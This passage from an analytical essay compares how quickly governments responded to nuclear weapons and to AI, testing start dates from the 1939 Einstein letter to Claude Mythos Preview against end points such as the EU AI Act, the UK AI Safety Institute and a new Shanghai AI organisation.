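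The second attempt succeeded. In April 1940, when Szilárd raised secrecy with Roosevelt's uranium committee, an admiral who was sitting in suggested that the scientists might like to censor themselves. Two months later Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, did what the admiral had proposed. He wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send every paper on fission to a committee of physicists, which would decide whether it was safe to print. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks, according to Weart, American research on fission was under complete censorship without any government involvement. (A physicist whom Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes put the end of free research in 1941, so the change may have looked less sudden from outside.)

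This was a working system of control, run by volunteers, ten months after Einstein signed the letter. It is harder to say whether it achieved much. Fermi's measurements had shown that graphite would work in a reactor, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish them. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war short of heavy water, the alternative. Weart thinks that publication might have changed the course of the war. Ord is more cautious, because Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal in 1940 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. MIRI reports that Grace concluded Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when famous names disappeared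 from the journals.

In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. The promise had some force, since the Americans obtained British consent before they bombed Japan. It was an international agreement on the use and spread of a new weapon, signed less than nine months after the Chicago pile first went critical. But it bound only two allies, and no legislature had seen it.

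The Combined Development Trust was an Anglo-American body for buying uranium and thorium, the raw materials of nuclear energy. By Ord's figures, the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. Groves relied on this when he predicted a long American monopoly. But as Ord points out, uranium is so common in low-grade ore that nobody could have kept it from a determined state for long. The Trust also lost the two countries some goodwill. Soviet intelligence found out about the Trust in early 1945 and could see that the Soviet Union's allies were trying to shut the country out.

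These arrangements governed who could have the technology but did little to restrain the states that already had it. It would be strict to exclude them from nuclear governance for that reason, because the NPT also leaves existing arsenals in place.

Niels Bohr wanted something closer to what Baruch later proposed. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it and to open talks on international control. Churchill immediately rejected the idea. Accounts of the meeting with Roosevelt conflict. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him on to Churchill. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr left believing he had made an impression, but that Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. The order of events supports Zaidi and Dafoe, since Bohr had seen Churchill three months before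 he saw Roosevelt. Their account also fits a note that Roosevelt and Churchill initialed in September 1944, which rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project with a view to international control and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. The two leaders had thus considered the idea and turned it down almost eleven months before Hiroshima.

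## Starting points for AI governance

In 1942 a member of Congress had no way of learning about the Chicago pile. By contrast, researchers and companies announced the events that people use as starting points for AI, and any official could have read about them. For AI it is harder to say which announcement gave a government a reason to act. The usual candidates produce the following delays in years.

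| Start date | To the UK AI Safety Institute (2 November 2023) | To the EU AI Act in force (1 August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 30 September 2012 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

### AlexNet, 2012

AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, which gave research teams 1.2 million labelled photographs and tested their programs on 100,000 new ones. A program could make five guesses per photograph from 1,000 categories, and scored an error if none was right. The team trained the network's 60 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, for about a week on two graphics cards. AlexNet's error rate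 was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best entry from any other team, according to the results page of ImageNet (2012).

The usual start date, 30 September 2012, is the submission deadline for the ImageNet competition that AlexNet entered. According to ImageNet's timetable, participants saw preliminary results on 8 October, and the full results came out on 13 October. Nobody outside Toronto could have responded to AlexNet in September, but moving the start date by thirteen days barely changes a delay of eleven years.

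Computer scientists noticed AlexNet at once. Very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before it and almost all did afterwards, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025). Google bought the company that AlexNet's three creators had founded.

Governments took about four years to take notice. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the term "artificial intelligence" through the documents of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. The term appears in a speech by the French president in 1982, then effectively disappears until 2016. That October, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which cited the ImageNet image-recognition challenge as an example of progress that had surprised experts.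 The best error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human error rate of about 5%.

The White House therefore knew about the rapid advance but saw no reason for a general law. The council wanted regulators to start from existing rules for cars and aircraft, and to adapt them if AI changed the risks. It expected machines with general, human-level intelligence to be at least decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

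One could start in 2012 because later systems, including ChatGPT, grew out of the approach that AlexNet made standard, which was to train a large neural network on a great deal of data using graphics processors. But AlexNet itself only labelled photographs. Its foreseeable harms were those of better image recognition, such as surveillance, and it had no evident catastrophic use. To regulate it as the beginning of something more dangerous, a government would have had to guess that the same approach would later produce machines that write essays and computer code, which few specialists expected. Whether an era began in 2012 is also open to dispute, since the council dated the current wave of progress to around 2010.

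If the measurement should start when a government first showed that it understood what was happening, October 2016 is a better date than September 2012. The EU AI Act took 7.8 years from that date. Hardly anyone proposes 2016, presumably because a government report is a dull starting point.

### GPT-3, 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight versions, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They tested them on translation, trivia, arithmetic and other tasks without training them separately for each one. Instead, they described each task in ordinary words, sometimes with a few worked examples.

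Larger versions generally did better and gained more from the examples. The largest answered 64% of the questions in a trivia test with no examples and 71% with several, which equalled or beat systems trained specially for the test under the same conditions. Human judges could barely tell its short news articles from real ones. On other tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did little better than chance. The trend across the eight sizes was the important result because it suggested that a developer could get a more generally capable system by building a bigger one.

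The paper also contains a public assessment of the danger. Brown and colleagues monitored online forums where people discuss fraud, malware and disinformation, and found talk of misusing language models but no successful attempt. Professional threat analysts told them that state-backed groups did not seem to be using such models either. Brown and colleagues judged the threat from low- and mid-skilled criminals "not immediate", but warned that more reliable models, which they expected researchers to build eventually, could change this.

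A legislator who read this in May 2020 would have learned that a problem was coming but not that it was urgent. Specialists went further. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among researchers about GPT-3, lists questions they thought needed answers, including what tests could show whether a language model was safe to use in a particular setting. Thirty-three months later, the British government announced an institute to develop and run such tests.

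GPT-3 is therefore a good candidate for the start date if the comparison should begin when evidence for general-purpose AI became public. Its weakness is that few people saw the evidence for themselves. OpenAI kept a waiting list for access until November 2021, and although the paper was freely available, 75 pages of mostly test scores are unlikely to persuade a parliament to act. This objection is weaker for a ministry, which can employ people to read such papers, and at least one government did propose rules for models of this kind in 2022.

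### ChatGPT, 2022

ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public. It gained a million users within days and 100 million within months, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that begins its comparison of AI and nuclear weapons with ChatGPT's release. Four months after the release, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, according to a Pew poll that Kraus cites. The G7 launched a series of talks on generative AI during 2023. Kraus says that the world, loosely speaking, "woke up" to AI in early 2023.

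ChatGPT's launch was a much smaller step technically. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, ChatGPT was a refined version of a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had already described the refinement method in March 2022. People ranked several answers to the same request, and developers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The people judging the answers preferred those from a model with 1.3 billion parameters refined this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

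The same paper acknowledged that models which follow instructions better are also easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation. It listed safeguards that a company could apply if it controlled access, such as banning certain uses, monitoring for abuse and cutting off offenders. A government could therefore have known how such a system worked and what might go wrong nearly nine months before ChatGPT was released, but it could not have known that so many people would want one.

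ChatGPT's release is a good start date for measuring how fast politics moves once the public is paying attention, because legislatures respond to voters and few voters had an opinion about language models before December 2022. Bick and colleagues' mass-market rule gives the same date. But a delay counted from ChatGPT measures the response to a successful product. The delay would have been different if OpenAI had released the same system in the spring, even though the capability and its risks would have been the same.

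### GPT-4, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. This time the model itself was much better. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its results on exams written for people. The most famous result is from a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th.

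The jump was probably smaller than those percentiles suggest. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups and put it at the 68th percentile of people sitting the July exam and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers. On the written papers alone, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. However, the 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 does not depend on the comparison group, and even by the lower figures GPT-4 could compete with qualified lawyers in an exam that GPT-3.5 had failed.

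On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. On 24 April, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind systems like GPT-4. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. On 30 May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

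GPT-4 was therefore a real advance accompanied by public alarm, which neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT was. However, the alarm is hard to attribute to GPT-4 alone, because the people who signed the letter in March had also seen four months of ChatGPT and a race among large companies to copy it. Without that race, GPT-4 might have received as little public notice as GPT-3 did.

The date of the advance is also less certain than the date of the release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI then spent months testing it. Microsoft put it into Bing in February 2023 but did not disclose this until the model's official launch. For about seven months after training ended, outsiders judged the technology by weaker models. Among the usual AI candidates for a start date, this is the closest to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which lasted years rather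 than months.

Counting from GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT hardly changes the delay to the EU Act, which falls from 1.7 years to 1.4, but it cuts the delay to the British institute by almost a third, from 337 days to 233.

### Rules made before ChatGPT

Counting from the release of ChatGPT excludes every earlier AI governance measure, just as counting from the bombing of Hiroshima excludes the Quebec Agreement. The AI count excludes more measures than the nuclear count does, and most of them were public.

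| Measure | Date | Time before ChatGPT | Years after AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles on AI | 22 May 2019 | 3.5 years | 6.6 |
| European Commission's proposal for the AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 1.6 years | 8.6 |
| UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI | 23 November 2021 | 1.0 year | 9.1 |
| US controls on exports of AI chips to China | 7 October 2022 | 54 days | 10.0 |
| China's rules on deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 5 days | 10.2 |

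The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended that AI systems be transparent, robust and safe, and that somebody be accountable for them. Several non-member countries also signed up. In 2020, the 15 founding members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, based their work on the same principles. The UNESCO recommendation covered similar topics, and all 193 member states of that UN agency adopted it. Neither recommendation is binding, but both are international agreements on AI, so governments were already cooperating before ChatGPT.

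China's rules on "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, were binding. They required providers to label synthetic content that might mislead the public, and they covered chatbots because their definition explicitly included question-and-answer dialogue. The ministries signed the rules on 25 November 2022 and published them on 11 December, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. The delay from ChatGPT's release is therefore minus 5 days if measured to signature and 41 days if measured to entry into force. A reader who saw only the second figure might mistake the rules for a quick response to ChatGPT, but officials had put them out for public comment in January 2022.

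The American chip controls limited China's access to the processors needed to train large models. They regulate hardware, so they do not belong in a count of AI laws, but they show that US national security officials were acting on AI before ChatGPT was released.

### What ChatGPT changed in the EU AI Act

Measuring from ChatGPT's release misrepresents the EU AI Act more than any other end event. The Act entered into force 1,198 days after the Commission proposed it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 588 days into that period. The Commission had already set out its plans in a white paper in February 2020, three months before the GPT-3 paper, so neither system prompted the EU to legislate.

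The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It called for a ban on a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school counted as high-risk, and their makers would have to manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Chatbots would have to tell people they were talking to a machine. All of these rules were proposed before ChatGPT was released, and they survive in some form in the final Act.

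A scheme based on uses is hard to apply to a model with no particular use. The proposal had no provisions for such models, and the drafters argued about them for the next two and a half years.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| 29 November 2021 | Draft by the Slovenian presidency of the Council | Exempt, unless somebody applies it to a regulated use |
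| May 2022 | Draft by the French presidency | Duties for systems that might serve high-risk uses |
| 6 December 2022 | Common position of the member states | Similar duties, with details left to later Commission rules |
| 14 June 2023 | Position of the European Parliament | Duties for all "foundation models", with extra ones for generative AI |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful |

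The EU member states' ambassadors settled the text of their common position on the AI Act on 18 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the member states formally adopted it six days after the release. The position was therefore not a quick reaction to ChatGPT. The idea of regulating general-purpose AI was already in the bill, partly thanks to France.

The legislators gave that idea its present form after ChatGPT's release. The final Act devotes a separate chapter, with six of its 113 articles, to general-purpose models. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, publish a summary of its training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect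 the model from theft. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that much computation, so the threshold is aimed at a later generation. The legislators also added a requirement for providers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a machine-detectable form.

ChatGPT also created new opposition to these rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for self-regulation, 18 months after France had proposed binding duties. Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, a French AI start-up that raised 105 million euros in June 2023. One of its co-founders, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act could kill the company. The dispute held up the final negotiations. ChatGPT may have both strengthened and delayed the Act, though nobody can say when a law without the new chapter would have passed.

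The 1.7 years from ChatGPT to the Act is therefore a fair measure only for the chapter on general-purpose models and the marking rule. Even for that chapter, the count stops early, because the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 2.7 years after ChatGPT. For the rest of the Act, the count should start before April 2021, and only AlexNet and GPT-3 are early enough among the four usual dates. GPT-3 is also a poor fit because it came after the white paper.

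### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

A more recent candidate is 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Mythos Preview could also write programs to exploit such flaws, largely without human help. Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations so they could fix their software before others built similar models.

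In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls telling someone from the national-security world that he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade. The person laughed and replied, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the remark "fundamentally true" because Mythos changed the terms of the debate.

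Taken literally, the remark is false, because the 2022 chip controls were national-security measures and the EU had passed its AI Act. It may well describe accurately how it felt in one part of Washington, but it is an anonymous comment that Rinehart recalls in passing. His stronger evidence is the sequence of official steps that followed.

| US step | Date in 2026 | Days after Mythos Preview | Years after ChatGPT |
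|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs | 7 April | 0 | 3.4 |
| Executive order on advanced AI and security | 2 June | 56 | 3.5 |
| Export restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 12 June | 66 | 3.5 |
| Partial exemption for Mythos 5 | 26 June | 80 | 3.6 |
| Restriction lifted | 30 June | 84 | 3.6 |

The first step came on the day of the announcement because officials already knew about the model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic had briefed the government's cybersecurity agency and its centre for AI standards beforehand. In late March, security researchers also found a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had left exposed by mistake. A delay counted from 7 April therefore leaves out time when the government and some of the public knew about the model.

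The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Under the order, developers may let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order this administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release.

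The order does not name Mythos, but its subject, the ability of AI to find and exploit software flaws, matches what Anthropic had announced eight weeks earlier. Rinehart treats it as the first sign of a new approach. The link is plausible, but there were other developments that spring. Google, Microsoft and other companies had agreed in May to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Drafting must have begun some time before 2 June, so the government first reacted in less than 56 days, although the finished policy took that long.

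On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a stricter and much more unusual restriction. Its letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented, because the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled export. The department had also long held that using software over the internet is not an export.

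The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, but its date is well established. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. On 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. He then withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, a dated record of government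 measures, gives 30 June for the withdrawal. The restriction lasted 18 days, which Fortune (2026) rounds to two weeks.

The 66-day count from Mythos Preview to this restriction is doubtful because the letter concerned different models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards meant to block its use for cyberattacks, and it believed the government had learned of a way around them. If that prompted the restriction, the response came within three days of the launch. Anthropic also said the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. By Anthropic's account, the government was reacting to a report about a product's safeguards, and the leap in ability announced in April was only background.

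None of these steps is a law, a new public body or a treaty, so none can replace the EU Act or the British institute as an end event. If the start date is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, the delays to those two events are negative, because the institute was already 2.4 years old and the Act had been in force for 1.7 years.

### Start dates keep getting later

A writer in 2017 would probably have dated the beginning of modern AI to AlexNet. Later writers could instead choose GPT-3 by 2021, ChatGPT or GPT-4 by 2023, and Mythos by the summer of 2026. Each new start date makes the next governance response look quick.

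| Start date | A response that came later | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | White House report, 12 October 2016 | 4.0 years |
| GPT-3 | Commission's proposal for the AI Act, 21 April 2021 | 328 days |
| ChatGPT | £100 million for the UK taskforce, 24 April 2023 | 145 days |
| GPT-4 | The same £100 million | 41 days |
| Mythos Preview | US executive order, 2 June 2026 | 56 days |

Part of the drop from four years to less than two months may reflect governments getting faster, since officials now know the companies and have staff who can test a model. But the figures would shrink even if nobody had learned anything, because a writer who always counts from the latest alarming model can never find a delay longer than the gap before the next one. The gaps between the five candidates are 7.7 years, 2.5 years, 104 days and 3.1 years. Such a figure can also mean little. The Commission's is 328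 days, but its plans were older than GPT-3.

Choosing a late start date is lead-time bias in reverse, because it makes the measured response time shorter. This error is harder to notice than choosing too early a date because the people who make it are usually sincere. Someone who first took AI seriously in April 2026, or first used a chatbot in December 2022, will naturally feel that the relevant history began then.

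A later start date is sometimes right. If Mythos Preview created a danger that did not exist before, no government could have responded to it in 2012 or 2022, and 56 days is a reasonable measure of how long the order took. The later date is appropriate only for measures that address the new danger, which include the order's tests of cyberattack skills but not the EU's rules on hiring software.

Anyone who moves the AI start date in this way should be willing to move the nuclear one too. The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, on 1 November 1952. Thirteen months later, Eisenhower made the proposal that led to the IAEA. The agency took 4.7 years to establish if we count from the hydrogen bomb test, instead of 12.0.

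## Every pairing of start dates worked out

Three nuclear start dates (the 1939 letter, the Chicago pile and Hiroshima) and four AI start dates (AlexNet, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4) make twelve pairings. Each pairing has a delay ratio, calculated from delays in days, for each kind of end event. A ratio below 1 means that AI governance was faster. The tables omit Claude Mythos Preview because the EU AI Act and the British institute came before it.

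### The first law

Nuclear delays here run to the signing of the US Atomic Energy Act, and AI delays run to the EU AI Act's entry into force. Each delay is in brackets beside its start date.

| Nuclear start date | AlexNet (4,323 days) | GPT-3 (1,526 days) | ChatGPT (610 days) | GPT-4 (506 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 letter (2,556 days) | 1.69 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Chicago pile (1,338 days) | 3.23 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
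| Hiroshima (360 days) | 12.01 | 4.24 | 1.69 | 1.41 |

AI governance was faster in five of the twelve pairings. The ratio is sixty times higher in the bottom left cell than in the top right, although every cell compares the same two laws.

AI governance is slower than nuclear governance in seven of the twelve pairings. If the nuclear clock starts at Hiroshima, AI is slower with all four AI dates, because Truman signed the American law within a year and the EU needed more than sixteen months even from GPT-4. AI is also slower against all three nuclear dates if its clock starts at AlexNet. Of the six pairings that use neither Hiroshima nor AlexNet, AI is faster in five. The exception is GPT-3 against the pile, where AI is slower by 188 days.

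Some disputes about start dates therefore don't affect whether AI or nuclear governance was faster. For every nuclear start date, the result is the same whether the AI clock starts at ChatGPT or GPT-4. The result is also the same whether the nuclear clock starts at the letter or the pile, unless the AI clock starts at GPT-3.

The table counts the nuclear law to its signature but the EU's AI law to its entry into force, which is slightly unfair to the EU. Counting both laws to signature takes 49 days off each AI delay. This lowers the ratio for GPT-4 against Hiroshima from 1.41 to 1.27 and the ratio for GPT-3 against the pile from 1.14 to 1.10, but no verdict changes. The verdicts also stay the same if the EU count runs to 2 August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

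Treating the two laws differently can reverse one verdict. The American commission started work 513 days after Hiroshima, and the European law entered into force 506 days after GPT-4. Measured between those dates, AI governance was faster by a week. That comparison is hard to defend because it uses the date the American law began operating but the date the European law entered into force.

### The first state body

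For the first specialised state body, the nuclear count stops when the US Atomic Energy Commission started work, and the AI count stops when Britain announced its AI Safety Institute.

| Nuclear start date | AlexNet (4,050 days) | GPT-3 (1,253 days) | ChatGPT (337 days) | GPT-4 (233 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 letter (2,709 days) | 1.50 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Chicago pile (1,491 days) | 2.72 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
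| Hiroshima (513 days) | 7.89 | 2.44 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

AI governance is faster in eight of the twelve pairings. This time the result depends almost entirely on the AI start date. Starting from AlexNet makes AI governance slower against every nuclear date, while starting from ChatGPT or GPT-4 makes it faster against every one. The nuclear date changes the result only if the AI start date is GPT-3, in which case AI governance is faster when the nuclear count starts at the letter or the pile and slower when it starts at Hiroshima.

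Ending the nuclear count five months earlier, when the Atomic Energy Act created the commission, is fairer to the American side because the British date is also that of an announcement. The faster side stays the same in all eight pairings, but two of the margins become narrow. The interval from ChatGPT is now 23 days shorter than the one from Hiroshima, down from 176, and the interval from GPT-3 is 85 days shorter than the one from the pile, down from 238.

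Changing which body counts as "first" reduces AI's lead more. If the nuclear count stops at the French Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, founded 73 days after Hiroshima, AI is faster in only five pairings. AI is now slower when counted from ChatGPT or GPT-4 against Hiroshima, and from GPT-3 against the pile.

### Break-even dates

A break-even date is the AI start date at which the two delays would be equal, which is the date of the AI end event minus the nuclear delay. The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the nuclear delay counted from Hiroshima is 360 days, so the break-even date is 7 August 2023, and any later start date makes AI governance faster.

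| Nuclear start date | First law, EU AI Act in force | First law, EU AI Act signed | First state body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 letter | 2 August 2017 | 14 June 2017 | 2 June 2016 |
| Chicago pile | 2 December 2020 | 14 October 2020 | 3 October 2019 |
| Hiroshima | 7 August 2023 | 19 June 2023 | 7 June 2022 |

These dates are more useful than the ratios to anyone who prefers a start date outside the usual four. One such date is October 2016, when a White House report cited the rapid progress in image recognition. If AI governance is timed from that report and nuclear governance from the 1939 letter, AI was slower to get a first law, because the report came before August 2017, but faster to get a first state body, because it came after June 2016.

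The closest result comes from starting the AI count on 12 June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. The EU AI Act was signed 2,558 days later, compared with 2,556 days between Einstein's letter and the signing of the Atomic Energy Act. AI governance was slower by two days in seven years, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion about governments.

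The finding that AI governance was slower when counting from GPT-3 and the pile is nearly as fragile, because it depends on dating GPT-3 by its paper. A writer who thinks GPT-3 became available only when OpenAI dropped the waiting list for access, in November 2021, would start the count eleven months after the break-even date and find AI governance faster by that margin.

The conclusion that nuclear governance produced its first law faster than AI governance is much more robust when the nuclear count starts at Hiroshima. AI governance would be faster only if its count started almost five months after GPT-4's release.

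### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The case that AI has an international agency founded by treaty depends on the organisation that 29 states agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026. Its legal form is fairly conventional. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law, goes through the founding Agreement article by article. A Council of member states makes the decisions, supported by a Secretariat. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with at least a year's notice. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, training people, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras does not list inspection, for which the IAEA is best known, among these tasks,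 but a treaty can found an organisation without giving it inspection powers.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members: 16 in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Eight of them, Dominica and the seven that Fudan University named, joined after the ceremony. The list includes Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. By 9 November the number had reached 38, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Cao and Sun (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

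The founding date is difficult to determine. The states signed the Agreement on 16 July, but a signature normally does not bring a treaty like this into force, and Article 15 requires three ratifications. President Xi Jinping nevertheless announced the organisation's establishment on 17 July, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes it as already created.

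China ratified first, when the standing committee of its legislature approved the Agreement on 6 November. Beijing Daily published the full decision as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Russian government had accepted the Agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. If acceptance counts as ratification, that makes two of the three ratifications. On 9 November the Chinese spokesman spoke of advancing the work of setting up the organisation, which also suggests that it was in preparation.

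Three is a very low number compared with the 18 ratifications that the IAEA's statute needed, at least three of which had to come from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Magliveras points out that if the new organisation began work with only three members, two would make a quorum and a single vote could carry a decision. This would happen only if the other member present abstained, since decisions without consensus need two-thirds of the members present and voting. He doubts that an organisation of that size would have much purpose. Anyone applying the dates strictly would still have to count it from the day the Agreement enters into force.

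Measuring both agencies from proposal to signature avoids the start-date problem, because each began with a public proposal. Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed the AI organisation in July 2025, and states signed the Agreement a year later. Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute opened for signature almost three years later. China was quicker, but it was recruiting willing partners, whereas Eisenhower's proposal needed Soviet participation.

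### If no agency exists yet

If the IAEA is dated from its statute's entry into force, an AI agency counts as founded only at its third ratification. If that has not happened by 6 December 2026, or if a reader rejects the agency because the United States is not a member, the AI delay is still running on that date. It is then at least 14.2 years from AlexNet, 6.5 from GPT-3, 4.0 from ChatGPT and 3.7 from GPT-4. The IAEA took 18.0 years from Einstein's letter, 14.7 from the Chicago pile and 12.0 from Hiroshima.

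Of the twelve pairings, only AlexNet with Hiroshima is settled, and in that one AI governance is slower. The other eleven are still open. AI governance will turn out slower in those if enough time passes without an agency being founded, and it can turn out faster only if someone founds one before then.

The parity date is the day on which AI's delay will equal the nuclear one if there is still no agency.

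| Nuclear start date | AlexNet | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 letter | 27 September 2030 | 25 May 2038 | 26 November 2040 | 10 March 2041 |
| Chicago pile | 28 May 2027 | 23 January 2035 | 27 July 2037 | 8 November 2037 |
| Hiroshima | 22 September 2024 (passed) | 20 May 2032 | 22 November 2034 | 6 March 2035 |

The next deadline is 28 May 2027. If the Agreement enters into force before then and the organisation counts, AI governance will have been faster from AlexNet than nuclear governance was from the pile. If that hasn't happened by then, AI governance will be slower on this pairing, whatever happens later. Time alone won't decide any other pairing until September 2030.

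The NPT has no AI counterpart, so all twelve of its pairings are open. Their parity dates run from 26 August 2035, for AlexNet against Hiroshima, to 11 February 2052, for GPT-4 against the letter.

### If the Shanghai organisation counts

A reader who accepts the signing of 16 July 2026 as the founding gets a finished interval.

| Nuclear start date | AlexNet (5,037 days) | GPT-3 (2,240 days) | ChatGPT (1,324 days) | GPT-4 (1,220 days) |
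|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 letter (6,571 days) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Chicago pile (5,353 days) | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hiroshima (4,375 days) | 1.15 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

AI is now faster in eleven of the twelve pairings. The choice of start dates barely affects this result, because the IAEA came so late that AI can still be faster even if its clock starts seven years earlier. The decision to count the IAEA matters far more, since counting it raises AI's total from no settled wins to eleven.

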